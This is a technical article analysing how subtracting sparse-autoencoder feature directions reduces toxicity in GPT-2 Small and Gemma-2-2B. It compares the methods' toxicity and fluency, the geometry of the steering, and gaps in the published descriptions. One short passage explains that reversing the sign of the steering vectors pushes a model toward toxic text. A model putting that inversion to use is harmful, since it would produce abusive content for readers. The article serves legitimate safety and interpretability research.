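| Method | Token where the feature fires at 5 | Silent token in the same sentence | Token in a harmless sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Per-token steering, strength 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
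| Per-input steering, strength 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Constant steering, strength 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Constant steering, strength 2.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If a feature's activation on a token is 5, ablation subtracts 5 units along the feature's decoder direction. Constant steering subtracts between 20 and 100 units, depending on the chosen strength. It subtracts the same amount on tokens where the feature is inactive, which ablation leaves unchanged.

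If the feature's activation is 5 and the experimenter subtracts 20, −15 is left along the decoder direction. At strength 2.5, which subtracts 100, the result is −95, or −100 on a token where the feature is inactive. The weakest steering subtracts 20, so it leaves a positive amount only on tokens where the activation is above 20. At any strength above 1, the result is negative on every token. But SAE activations can't be negative. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) describes the SAE's output as a non-negative combination of features, so a toxic feature contributes nothing at its lowest activation, zero, and no text produces a value like −95.

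An SAE run on the steered stream would have to use other features to represent the overshoot. In the three-dimensional example, the stream was (2.5, 1.9, 2.4), and the insult feature contributed 3 units along (0, 0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 6 units instead of 3 gives (2.5, −1.7, −2.4). The dictionary also had a place-name feature with the direction (0.8, 0, −0.6), which points partly away from the insult direction. Suppose its encoder weights equal this direction and its bias is −1. Before steering, its reading was 0.56 − 1, which is negative, so the feature was inactive. After steering, the reading is 3.44 − 1 = 2.44, so subtracting too much of the insult direction activates the place-name feature.

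Subtracting a vector can make the residual stream vector longer. If the toxic direction is perpendicular to a stream vector of length 100, subtracting 100 units along that direction makes the vector about 141 units long. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports that subtracting 1,000 units along one decoder direction in a Qwen model made the stream vector 1.57 times as long.

Goyal and colleagues found that strong steering, which pushes a feature's contribution below zero, reduces toxicity much more than ablation, which only removes the contribution. One likely reason is that ablation has no effect on a token where the feature is inactive, even if the model is about to produce a swear word. Another is that a model has several toxic directions, and later layers can add toxic information back to the residual stream after the edit. A large subtraction may outweigh these other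 contributions by making toxic words less likely overall. However, it also gives later layers vectors unlike those they normally process, and in GPT-2 Small the text eventually becomes incoherent.

### Reversing the sign

Adding the decoder direction instead of subtracting it pushes the model towards toxic text. Duan gives a simple approximation for the change in the model's token scores:

$$\Delta \ell \approx \alpha\, J v_f$$

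The matrix $J$ describes how sensitive each score is to small changes in the stream. Replacing $\alpha$ with $-\alpha$ reverses the change, so the words that steering was suppressing become more likely. The approximation holds only for small steps, and at larger ones the effects of $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ may not be exact opposites.

Much SAE steering adds the decoder direction because researchers want to see a concept appear. The dog-feature tutorial adds 240 units, nearly twice the maximum activation. Goyal and colleagues warn that people could generate more toxic text by adding the steering vectors from their paper. This would require access to the model's internal activations but no retraining.

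### Gaps in the published description

Goyal and colleagues describe the threshold for triggering steering in two ways. In the main text, it is a fraction of the feature's maximum activation, set to 0.1. In an appendix, it seems to be an absolute activation of 0.1, just high enough to exclude tokens on which the feature is barely active. For a feature with a maximum activation of 40, the threshold would be 4 under the first description and 0.1 under the second, so a token that activates the feature at 2 would trigger steering only under the second.

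Their results suggest that the threshold is a plain activation value rather than a fraction of the maximum. They tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on several features and found no significant differences. If these were fractions, the highest threshold would restrict steering to tokens with an activation above 36, when the maximum is 40. Such tokens are rare, so steering would almost stop and toxicity should have gone back up. As plain values, all five thresholds are tiny compared with the maximum and would select nearly the same tokens.

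The trigger formula also lacks the encoder bias. A feature's activation is $\sigma(w_f \cdot x + b_f)$, but the printed condition compares only $w_f \cdot x$ with the threshold. Suppose the bias is −7. A toxic token with $w_f \cdot x = 12$ has an activation of 5, so steering switches on correctly. A neutral token with $w_f \cdot x = 3$ has an activation of zero, because 3 − 7 is negative, but the printed formula would still steer it because 3 exceeds the threshold of 0.1. With a strongly negative bias, per-token steering could become nearly constant.

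This is probably a notation error. Goyal and colleagues write on their workshop poster that conditional steering starts when the "feature activation", which would include the bias, exceeds a threshold. If the code follows the printed formula instead, the conditional results come from a much less selective method than the text suggests.

The formulas also don't specify how per-input steering works once the model starts generating text. To save computation, programs usually store the results for earlier tokens and run the model only on the newest one. If the steering code checked only that token, it would miss features triggered only by the prompt, and per-input steering would behave like per-token steering after the prompt.

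Goyal and colleagues published the paper at EMNLP, a language processing conference, in November 2025, and they promise in it to release their code upon acceptance. Reproducing the conditional results requires checking the threshold, the bias and the handling of earlier tokens in that code, and reproducing the ablation results requires checking whether the code restores the reconstruction error.

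## How much does steering reduce toxicity?

In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, strong constant steering lowered GPT-2 Small's average toxicity score almost to zero and Gemma-2-2B's to about 0.11. Feature ablation lowered the scores by only 0.05 to 0.14. At the strengths that brought GPT-2 Small close to zero, nearly all of its text was incoherent. Gemma's text stayed about as fluent as before, so the Gemma result matters more to anyone who wants to use the method.

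### How the experiment works

Each result is the average Detoxify score of a model's continuations of the 1,199 challenging prompts. Goyal and colleagues compute this average for each model, layer, method and steering strength. The continuations are up to 20 tokens long and come from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

Greedy decoding is deterministic, so running the same setting twice should give the same text, but the choice of prompts still adds some uncertainty. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the standard error of the average is at most $0.5/\sqrt{1199}$, or about 0.014. A difference of 0.01 between two settings could therefore easily be due to the choice of prompts, while a difference of 0.1 is far too large for that.

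The published toxicity scores are slightly optimistic because they describe the best of several candidate features, not typical ones. If someone tested eight equally good features and reported only the lowest score, luck would make it about 0.02 too low on average, even with the largest possible standard error. Most of the reductions here are much larger than that.

An average score of 0.11 could mean that every continuation is slightly rude, or that 11% are blatantly toxic and the rest are clean, so Goyal and colleagues also counted the continuations that scored above 0.5. Steering again gave the lowest rates. They prefer the average because the right cutoff depends on the audience and the application. To check that the results didn't depend on Detoxify, they rescored one Gemma configuration with Perspective, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.91.

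### GPT-2 Small

Ablation lowered GPT-2 Small's toxicity score by about 0.14 at either layer. Lee and colleagues used Perspective to score GPT-2 Medium on the same prompts, and it averaged 0.453. If GPT-2 Small started at a similar level, ablation reduced its score by about a third.

Constant steering reduced toxicity much more, and its effect grew with steering strength. Subtracting the direction of feature 22454 at layer 5 brought the score almost to zero at strengths 2.0 and 2.5. Subtracting the direction of feature 10177 at layer 10 had a somewhat smaller effect but also brought the score close to zero at those strengths.

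Both conditional methods reduced toxicity less than constant steering did. Per-token steering reduced it least, with toxicity scores 0.05 to 0.12 higher than per-input steering's, and it did particularly badly at layer 10.

### Gemma-2-2B

Even the least effective feature in the study lowered Gemma's toxicity score to 0.32, so the unsteered score must have been higher. Ablation lowered the score by only 0.05 to 0.08, at most a quarter.

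Constant steering again reduced toxicity more at higher strengths. At a strength of 2.5, feature 14326 at layer 10 and feature 7579 at layer 20 each lowered the toxicity score to about 0.11, a reduction of more than 0.2, or at least roughly two-thirds.

Conditional steering nearly matched constant steering on Gemma, so it is more attractive there than on GPT-2 Small. At layer 10, per-input steering beat per-token steering, as it did in GPT-2 Small. At layer 20, per-token steering did better, and it was the best conditional method Goyal and colleagues tried on Gemma.

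One possible reason is that feature 7579, which is near the end of the model, fires just before a toxic word, early enough for per-token steering to prevent it. Another is that per-token steering subtracted more in total, since it isn't limited to the strongest feature.

### Features chosen by maximum activation

The results so far use features chosen by frequency. Goyal and colleagues repeated the experiment with features chosen by maximum activation. The table compares the two selection methods under constant steering at strength 2.5.

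| Model and layer | Chosen by frequency | Score | Chosen by maximum activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 5 | 22454 | near 0 | 21237 | higher than at layer 10 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 10 | 10177 | near 0 | 10177 | near 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 14326 | about 0.11 | 11992 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 7579 | about 0.11 | 13324 | 0.12 |

At layer 20 of Gemma, the two features worked about equally well. At layer 10, feature 11992 had no effect until the strength rose above 1.0, and even at 2.5 the score was still 0.32. The feature's direction seems to be poor for reducing toxicity. The steering probably wasn't too small, because the steering factor is proportional to the feature's maximum activation, and this ranking favours features with high maxima.

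In GPT-2 Small, the choice of feature also mattered more than the choice of layer. Steering at layer 5 gave the best result with feature 22454 but a worse one with feature 21237, which responds to the letters "prof".

Per-token steering worsened most when the features changed. With the new features, its toxicity scores were 0.1 to 0.2 higher than those of per-input steering across both models. At layer 20 of Gemma, where it had been the best conditional method, it lowered toxicity by just 0.12 with feature 13324. So its earlier success must have depended on feature 7579, or on the features that accompanied it, and not just on the layer's depth. Per-input steering was still nearly as effective as constant steering on Gemma, with scores only 0.02 higher on average.

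Ablating features chosen by maximum activation lowered GPT-2 Small's toxicity score by about 0.11 at both layers, compared with about 0.14 in the main results. The difference is puzzling at layer 10, where both rankings led to feature 10177, because ablating the same feature under greedy decoding should give the same result. Perhaps the best feature to ablate was not the best one to steer with, or the approximate figures cover some variation between layers.

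### The instruction-tuned model

Gemma-2-2B-IT is a version of the model that Google trained further to follow instructions. Goyal and colleagues steered it with SAEs trained on the base model. This could have failed, because the extra training might have changed the toxic directions.

The instruction-tuned model's toxicity score was 0.31 without steering. Across the five strengths, constant steering lowered it by 0.03 to 0.13 at layer 10 and by 0.06 to 0.19 at layer 20, so the best scores were about 0.18 and 0.12. The base model's directions worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned model as on the base model at layer 20, but lost some of their effect at layer 10.

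A developer may therefore be able to steer a chat model without training new SAEs for it. However, this is a limited test of a chat model because the prompts are fragments of web text rather than user requests.

### Tests by other teams

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on Gemma-2-2B, also with RealToxicityPrompts and Detoxify. It counted a result only if perplexity stayed below 1.5 times its unsteered level and the text hadn't collapsed into repetition. Under that rule, two existing methods that steer with SAE features at a single layer lowered toxicity by only 0.031 and 0.044.

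Their own method steers at several layers (four in Gemma-2-2B). It finds pairs of features, in SAEs at successive depths, that fire on the same prompts and have similar decoder directions. It keeps the 30 pairs most specific to toxic prompts, averages their decoder directions at each layer, and pushes the residual stream there away from that average. This lowered toxicity by 0.113, with a 95% lower bound of 0.050.

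These reductions are much smaller than the 0.2 or more that Goyal and colleagues achieved on the same model, but the steering was probably weaker too. In the published formula for the multi-layer method, the multiplier is at most 4, and the average of the unit-length directions has length at most 1. The method therefore moves the stream by at most 4 units at each layer, compared with 20 to 100 units under constant steering for a feature with a maximum activation of 40. The tests also differ in that Saadatinia and colleagues sampled text at random instead of using greedy decoding, and had only 50 toxic prompts.

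The measured reduction also varies between experiments, so the finding that steering reduces toxicity is more trustworthy than the exact size of the reduction. Two tests on Gemma used the same multiplier and the same 30 pairs, but toxicity fell by 0.075 in one and 0.229 in the other.

Harmless prompts left steering almost no toxicity to remove. Gemma's unsteered toxicity averaged 0.0092 on 100 such prompts, and steering at four layers lowered it to 0.0006. A reduction of 0.2 on the challenging prompts is therefore a poor guide to the change a user would notice on ordinary text.

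The approach also works on larger and newer models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the multi-layer method used SAEs at five layers and lowered toxicity by 0.128, while one of the single-layer SAE methods lowered it by 0.125. On Qwen3.5-27B, a model from 2026, Saadatinia and colleagues' method lowered toxicity by 0.212 to 0.451, depending on the steering strength. They found features using the same settings as for the smaller models.

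### Where toxic continuations come from

Goyal and colleagues' workshop poster ranks constant steering first at reducing toxicity, followed by conditional steering and then ablation. Each method differs from the next in how much it subtracts or which tokens it affects, so the gaps between their scores give some evidence about where the toxicity arises.

| Change in method | What it adds | Further reduction |
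|---|---|---|
| No steering to ablation | Removes the feature's own contribution | About 0.14 in GPT-2 Small, 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma |
| Ablation to per-token steering | Subtracts more on nearly the same tokens | About 0.07 in Gemma (layer 20, maximum-activation features) |
| Per-token to per-input steering | Steers the other tokens in the same text | 0.05 to 0.12 in GPT-2 Small |
| Per-input to constant steering | Steers texts where no toxic feature fires | About 0.02 in Gemma (maximum-activation features) |

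The modest effect of ablation suggests that most of the toxicity doesn't pass through the single ablated feature. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) similarly analysed GPT-2 Medium, Gemma-2-2B and two other models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, and concluded that DPO reduces toxicity only partly by weakening activity in toxic neurons.

The gap between per-token and per-input steering suggests that the model often computes a toxic word at a token where the toxic feature is inactive, and per-token steering doesn't edit that token. But steering may not need to edit that exact token. Eshraghi and colleagues compared steering every token with steering a random half of the tokens at the same strength. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering the random half kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. If each toxic word depended only on the edit at the token just before it, steering half the tokens should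 have kept only about half of the reduction.

Attention could explain this, because unsteered tokens draw on the steered ones before them. Steering every token may also push the model further than necessary. In one example from the paper, the unsteered model ended a chat log with a swear word and "depressed". Steering every token and steering a random half both changed the ending to "im so tired of this" and lowered the toxicity score from 0.17 to below 0.0001. Per-token steering may therefore fall short mainly because toxic features fire on so few tokens, not because it steers the wrong ones.

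The gap between per-input and constant steering in Gemma may be small because many of the challenging prompts already contain a swear word, so a toxic feature fires somewhere in most of the texts that would turn toxic. But the gap would also be small if the trigger fired on nearly every text, which could happen if the code omits the encoder bias, as the printed formula does. Counting how often the trigger fires on harmless prompts would show which explanation is right.

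Any large push might reduce toxicity, so the effect of constant steering may not depend on the direction chosen. On these prompts the most likely next word is often an insult, and a push in any direction could make the model produce a different word. Subtracting random directions of the same length would test this, but Goyal and colleagues don't report such a test.

In a related check, Saadatinia and colleagues replaced the trained SAEs with random projections and kept the rest of their method. On Gemma, toxicity still fell by 0.062, compared with 0.075 for the full method and 0.057 for a version that steered at one layer. There were too few prompts to tell these three results apart. On Llama, the random version gave no usable result, while the full method lowered toxicity by 0.090. The random version still chose its directions by comparing toxic prompts with harmless ones, so they may have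 pointed partly towards toxicity.

Feature 11992 is better evidence that the direction matters. Subtracting 2.5 times its maximum activation from every token left Gemma's toxicity score almost three times as high as steering with feature 14326 at the same layer did. If any large change to the activations were enough, the two features should have worked about equally well.

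## What does steering cost in fluency?

A model can score low on toxicity because it produces gibberish, so a low score is useful only if the text still reads naturally. To check this, Goyal and colleagues drew 250 continuations at random from each setting and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate how natural each one was as 0, 1 or 2. They told it to ignore relevance and wider context. A 0 meant the text was highly unnatural, for example incomprehensible or repetitive, and a 2 meant it was almost perfect. They avoided perplexity, the more common measure, because these prompts can make it unusually high even without steering.

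With 250 texts, the standard error of any percentage is at most about 3 points. A difference of a few points between two settings could therefore be due to chance, but the collapse in GPT-2 Small was far larger.

### Fluency and toxicity together

In GPT-2 Small, constant steering at strength 0.5 left the text about as fluent as normal. The share of incoherent text rose with strength, and at 1.5 and above, nearly every continuation at both layers was incoherent. Conditional steering largely preserved fluency at every strength. Gemma-2-2B's fluency stayed stable under almost all settings. The one clear exception was per-input steering at strength 2.5 in layer 20, which produced noticeably more incoherent text.

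The table sets these results beside the toxicity scores for the same settings.

| Model | Method | Toxicity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Ablation | Down by about 0.14 | Close to normal |
| GPT-2 Small | Constant, 0.5 | Higher than at 1.5 | Close to normal |
| GPT-2 Small | Constant, 1.5 | Higher than at 2.0 | Nearly all incoherent |
| GPT-2 Small | Constant, 2.0 and 2.5 | Near 0 | Nearly all incoherent |
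| GPT-2 Small | Per-input | Higher than constant | Largely preserved |
| GPT-2 Small | Per-token | 0.05 to 0.12 above per-input | Largely preserved |
| Gemma-2-2B | Ablation | Down by 0.05 to 0.08 | Close to normal |
| Gemma-2-2B | Constant, 2.5 | About 0.11 | Stable |
| Gemma-2-2B | Per-input, 2.5, layer 20 | Close to constant | Clearly worse |
| Gemma-2-2B | Per-token, layer 20 | Close to constant | Stable |

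For GPT-2 Small, the near-zero toxicity scores are therefore not usable results. Detoxify gives a low score to a string of unrelated harmless words, so some of the reduction at high strengths probably comes from the text becoming incoherent. The usable settings are ablation, constant steering at 0.5, and conditional steering. On Gemma, a developer can use constant steering at full strength in either layer.

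GPT-2 Small stays surprisingly fluent under per-input steering. Once a toxic feature fires, this method subtracts a vector from every token in the text, just as constant steering does, so at strength 2.5 the triggered texts should be about as incoherent as constantly steered ones. The most likely explanation is that the trigger fired on only some of the texts, so the average mixes incoherent text with unsteered text. Rating the triggered texts separately would show whether per-input steering harms fluency less when it is applied or is just applied less often.

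The exception in Gemma may have a different cause. Per-input steering uses the triggered feature with the highest activation, not the one that reduces toxicity most. A feature chosen this way probably also has a high maximum activation, so per-input steering may have subtracted a longer vector than constant steering at the same nominal strength.

### Why a large subtraction damages the text

Each attention and MLP layer takes a normalised copy of the residual stream as input. GPT-2's layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned weights. Gemma uses a variant that skips the subtraction. Before the weights are applied, the copy has nearly the same length whatever the length of the original, so the layer's output depends on the stream's direction and very little on its length. If a large new component takes up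 most of that fixed length, the other components shrink.

The size of this effect follows from some simple geometry. Let $R$ be the length of the stream vector $x$, and suppose the decoder direction $v$ has length one and is perpendicular to $x$. Steering with factor $\alpha$ gives $x' = x - \alpha v$. By Pythagoras, the new length is

$$\lVert x' \rVert = \sqrt{R^2 + \alpha^2}$$

The dot product of the old and new vectors is still $R^2$, because the added part is perpendicular to $x$. Dividing by the two lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them:

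$$\cos(x, x') = \frac{R^2}{R\sqrt{R^2 + \alpha^2}} = \frac{R}{\sqrt{R^2 + \alpha^2}}$$

A cosine of 1 means that the direction hasn't changed. The cosine also measures how much of the original content remains, because normalisation multiplies that content by the cosine.

Constant steering also makes different tokens' vectors more similar, because it adds the same component to all of them. If two tokens have perpendicular vectors of length $R$, steering raises the cosine between them from 0 to $\alpha^2/(R^2 + \alpha^2)$.

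| Steering factor | New length | Cosine with the original vector | Cosine between two tokens that were perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5R | 1.12R | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| R | 1.41R | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2R | 2.24R | 0.45 | 0.80 |

At a steering factor of $2R$, the original content is less than half its usual size in the normalised copy, and the vectors for two unrelated tokens point in similar directions. Later layers then have little information to tell one context from another.

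The formula assumes that the push is perpendicular to the token's vector, but a small overlap changes the result only slightly. If a toxic token has a vector of length 100, with 5 units along the decoder direction, subtracting 100 units gives a cosine of 0.69 instead of 0.71. The formula also fits the Qwen experiment in which steering made the stream 1.57 times as long. It predicts a cosine of 1/1.57, or 0.64, which is the value *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports.

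The effect on word choice is easiest to see when the edit happens just before the final normalisation. Suppose the unsteered model scores one word 3 points above another, making it about 20 times as likely. With a cosine of 0.45, the gap shrinks to about 1.3 points, and the first word is only about 4 times as likely. The subtracted direction also gives some words a fixed bonus and others a fixed penalty, whatever the sentence is about. If a word with a large bonus outscores the sensible choice, greedy decoding will always pick it. Goyal and colleagues similarly suspect that the incoherence comes mainly from trouble finding suitable replacement words, not from lost knowledge.

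In a real experiment, the edit happens earlier, so the remaining layers could in principle correct it, but the longer residual stream makes this harder. Each later layer's input is rescaled to roughly the usual length, so its update is also roughly the usual size. Adding that update to a stream 2.24 times as long changes the stream's direction less than half as much.

Steering a model that has no layer normalisation could test how much of the damage is due to normalisation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalisation from GPT-2 models of several sizes, up to GPT-2 XL. In these models, a large subtraction wouldn't automatically shrink everything else. If steering them caused the same collapse at the same strengths, the explanation above would be wrong or at least incomplete.

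### How large were the pushes?

The formula depends on the steering factor as a fraction of the vector's length, but most steering studies report only the raw factor. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that the same factor can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another, because the stream's length varies with depth and between model families. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that the length also grows with model size. Both papers therefore set the factor as a fraction of the stream's length. Goyal and colleagues scale by maximum activation, which doesn't account for that length.

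Results on the relative scale suggest that fractions well below 1 can reduce coherence. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steered a model between calm and stormy prose, using eight fractions from 0.05 to 0.5 at each of 28 layers. Coherence fell as the fraction rose, although fairly strong steering in the middle layers changed the style most effectively.

To place the toxicity experiments on this scale, we would need each feature's maximum activation and the typical length of the stream. Goyal and colleagues don't list the maximum activations, so we can only make rough estimates.

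*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports an average residual stream length of 772 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-IT, measured over all prompt tokens, including chat-format markers. In Qwen, the vectors for generated tokens were only about half as long as the prompt average, and the same may be true in Gemma. At strength 2.5, steering with the tutorial's dog feature would subtract 313 units. The cosine between the original and steered vectors would then be 0.93 for a stream length of 772, or 0.78 for half that length. A toxic feature with a similar maximum activation would leave most of Gemma's original vector intact even at the highest strength.

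The closest available number for GPT-2 Small comes from *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), which found that two real activations at the input to layer 6 are 82 units apart on average. The layer 5 SAE takes its input one layer earlier, so the scale there should be similar. Subtracting 82 units would move a token's vector about as far as replacing it with the vector of an unrelated token. If a toxic feature's maximum activation were 40, which is only a guess, steering would move the vector 20 units at strength 0.5 and 60 at strength 1.5. If the maxima are around that size, it isn't surprising that the text was fine at 0.5 and broken at 1.5.

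Not all the published numbers are consistent. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, steered Gemma-2-2B-IT with coefficients no larger than 20, a small fraction of 772. They still had to discard about 24% of their layer 20 results as degenerate, meaning the text had fewer than five tokens, repeated one token more than 15 times in a row, or had very high perplexity. The same coefficients made the text collapse at layer 24 but not at layer 22. Khan and colleagues attribute this to a larger activation scale at layer 24, about 188 compared with 75.

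For a fixed push, the formula predicts the opposite, because a longer vector turns less. Their explanation would make sense if the coefficient multiplied some measure of activation, as the steering strength does for Goyal and colleagues. Their scale is also far below 772 at neighbouring layers, so the two papers are probably measuring different things. Fluency results will be hard to compare between studies until researchers publish the lengths of both the subtracted vector and the stream.

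### Why did Gemma stay fluent?

Goyal and colleagues suggest two reasons why Gemma lost less fluency under steering than GPT-2 Small. Gemma is about 20 times as large and more capable, so steering may disrupt it less. Its SAEs also use JumpReLU, while GPT-2 Small's use ReLU. They didn't test either idea. A third possibility is that they steered Gemma less strongly, relative to the length of its vectors.

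Larger models can also become incoherent under strong steering. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B, a model ten times the size of Gemma-2-2B, at layers 0 to 15. All 313 responses passed a coherence threshold at strength 1, but only 63 passed at strength 3 and only 4 at strength 5. Larger models might still tolerate stronger steering than smaller ones. This experiment can't rule that out because it included no smaller model and steered at 16 layers instead of one.

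The activation function is a less likely explanation, at least for constant steering. Constant steering doesn't run the SAE while the model generates text, so the choice of ReLU or JumpReLU can't affect it directly. The function could matter only indirectly, by changing which decoder directions the SAE learned or how large its maximum activations are. GPT-2 Small's SAEs were trained with an L1 penalty, which shrinks activations. Smaller maximum activations mean weaker steering, which should have made GPT-2 Small more fluent rather than less.

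The evidence for push size is better. GPT-2 Small wrote nearly normal text at strength 0.5 and almost no coherent text at 1.5. The model, SAE and method were the same, so only the size of the subtraction can explain the change. Gemma also breaks if the push is large enough. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* subtracted the direction of a feature for phrases like "as an AI" at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned model. The variety of words in the text was 98% of normal at 200 units and 36% at 400. If Goyal and colleagues' toxic features have maxima below 80, even strength 2.5 would have subtracted less than 200 units, which was harmless in this test.

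Gemma stayed fluent under the pushes used in this experiment, but that doesn't show it would stay fluent under steering in general. It is unknown whether those pushes were smaller, relative to the stream's length, than the ones in GPT-2 Small. Anyone with the models and SAEs could easily check by measuring the maximum activations and the stream lengths. Repeating the experiment with pushes that are the same fraction of the stream's length in both models would then separate the effect of push size from everything else. Isolating the effect of the activation function would require training a ReLU SAE and a JumpReLU SAE on the same layer of the same model.

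The loss of fluency also depends on the direction of the push, not just its size. In one of the Gemma tests in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, adding three feature directions together made 58% of the answers to ordinary requests, such as a recipe for tomato soup, degenerate, compared with 1.7% for random directions of the same total length. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) similarly found that GPT-2 is more sensitive to pushes towards real activations than to pushes in random directions. Two toxic features with equal steering factors could therefore affect fluency differently. Khan and colleagues have begun to look for geometric properties that predict how a feature will respond to steering.

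### Loops and repetition features

Steered text can turn into word salad or repeat itself. The fluency judge gave both failures a 0, so the ratings don't show which was more common in GPT-2 Small.

Repetition might have a specific cause inside the model. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched for SAE features that make a model repeat itself. They used the same public SAEs for GPT-2 Small and the 16,384-feature SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They amplified one feature at a time, generated answers to questions, and measured the share of repeated words in each answer. They counted a feature as a repetition feature if this repeat score reached 0.4.

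On questions that ask for lists, amplifying all the repetition features in a layer raised the score from 0.37 to 0.72 at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small and from 0.28 to 0.68 at layer 22 of Gemma. Amplifying the same number of ordinary features left it at 0.37 in GPT-2 Small and raised it only to 0.32 in Gemma. Switching off the repetition features in GPT-2 Small lowered the score to 0.19.

Constant steering could trigger such features by accident. Subtracting past zero can activate features that point partly away from the toxic direction, as happened with the place-name feature in the earlier example. If some of those are repetition features, the model will start to loop. Yao and colleagues didn't subtract toxic directions, so this is a guess, but it is easy to test by running the SAE on steered text and checking which features become active. If repetition features are responsible, switching them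 off might allow stronger steering.

Yao and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 Small is more sensitive to repetition features than the larger models, which would fit its collapse under steering. Their results only partly support this. GPT-2 Small reached the highest scores, and its score rose more on two sets of questions, but on the list questions it rose by 0.35, compared with 0.40 for Gemma.

### Steering only some of the tokens

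If constant steering damages text partly by adding the same component to every token, steering fewer tokens should do less harm. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that uniform steering of Qwen3.6-27B reduced coherence as the strength increased, while two versions that steered more selectively shifted the activations less.

Eshraghi and colleagues steered random tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B, selecting each token with probability $p$. The table shows how much this lowered the toxicity of Gemma's text.

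| Probability | Tokens actually steered | Toxicity reduction | Compared with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.122 | 46% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 0.193 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 0.237 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 71% | 0.252 | 96% |
| 0.9 | 87% | 0.263 | 100% |

Steering about half of the tokens kept nine-tenths of the reduction in toxicity achieved by steering every token, and steering one token in nine kept almost half. Perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of steered tokens. Steering more than about half of the tokens therefore makes the text less fluent while reducing toxicity only a little further.

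This comparison fixes the size of the push at 35 units, a value Eshraghi and colleagues chose by steering every token and stopping just before fluency fell sharply. It doesn't show whether steering half the tokens is better than steering all of them more gently, which would also reduce the damage. In a separate task, making text more fearful, they found that the best push was larger when they steered a smaller share of tokens, so the two settings partly substitute for each other.

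Raw steering amounts, such as their limit of 35 units, don't transfer from one setup to another. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steering by 200 units along a different direction left the instruction-tuned Gemma's text almost as varied as before.

All of these results come from steering with three safeguards on. In a test on some of the Gemma prompts, the safeguards cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third of its level without them. Steering every token would have reduced fluency much more without the safeguards.

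The first safeguard rescales each steered vector to its original length. This doesn't change the input to the next part of the model, because normalisation removes differences in length. It should help later layers correct more of the disturbance, since their updates regain their usual size relative to the residual stream.

The second safeguard keeps the steered vector's component along the steering direction between 0 and 40. Taken literally, this would stop any subtraction at zero, so the method would remove the toxic component without making it negative. That would be closer to ablation than to the constant steering that broke GPT-2 Small. If the code follows the description, the modest loss of fluency is little evidence of what happens when an experimenter subtracts too much.

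The third safeguard is a repetition penalty, which makes words less likely once they have appeared in the text. It reduces loops without changing the activations, so a low repetition score under this penalty doesn't mean the model's internal state is normal.

Eshraghi and colleagues also tried steering only the opening tokens of the prompt. Steering the first 32 tokens in 90% of texts affected 27% of all tokens and lowered toxicity by 0.230. Steering a random 29% of tokens lowered it by 0.193. The results varied by about 0.03 in each case, so the difference may be due to chance, and random selection did better with other settings.

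They argue that any method for choosing which tokens to steer should have to beat random selection. Per-token steering, which selects tokens with the SAE's own toxicity detector, preserves fluency well, but Goyal and colleagues didn't compare it with steering an equal number of random tokens. In GPT-2 Small, where per-token steering reduced toxicity least, random selection might reduce toxicity more with the same loss of fluency.

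## What do the toxicity, fluency and benchmark scores miss?

Goyal and colleagues measured toxicity and fluency with two automatic judges, Detoxify and GPT-4o-mini. They checked each judge once, on continuations that Gemma-2-2B generated with feature 7579 at layer 20 ablated.

### Checking the judges

For the toxicity check, Goyal and colleagues also scored the continuations with Perspective. Its scores and rankings each had a correlation of 0.91 with Detoxify's, so the two classifiers put the texts in nearly the same order. But correlation doesn't measure whether the scores were at the same level. It would have been 1 if Perspective had given every text exactly half of Detoxify's score.

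Detoxify was trained on datasets that Jigsaw, the developer of Perspective, released for three public competitions, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* concludes that Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. The two classifiers could therefore make the same mistakes, which comparing them wouldn't reveal. Ablation barely affected Gemma's fluency, so the check also can't show how either classifier scores the incoherent text that GPT-2 Small generated under strong steering.

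For the fluency check, GPT-4o-mini rated the same 250 continuations three times. The ratings matched in 87.6% of cases. Some of those matches would occur by chance, which Krippendorff's alpha corrects for:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.77, so the judge's ratings disagreed with each other about a quarter as much as expected by chance. Goyal and colleagues call this substantial reliability.

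GPT-4o-mini could rate fluency consistently and still be biased. If it gave a lower rating to any text with a swear word, for example, it would do so on every run. Steering removes swear words, so the steered text would gain fluency points that could hide real damage. Comparing the ratings with human ones would reveal such a bias, but Goyal and colleagues report no human ratings. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that language model graders have known flaws.

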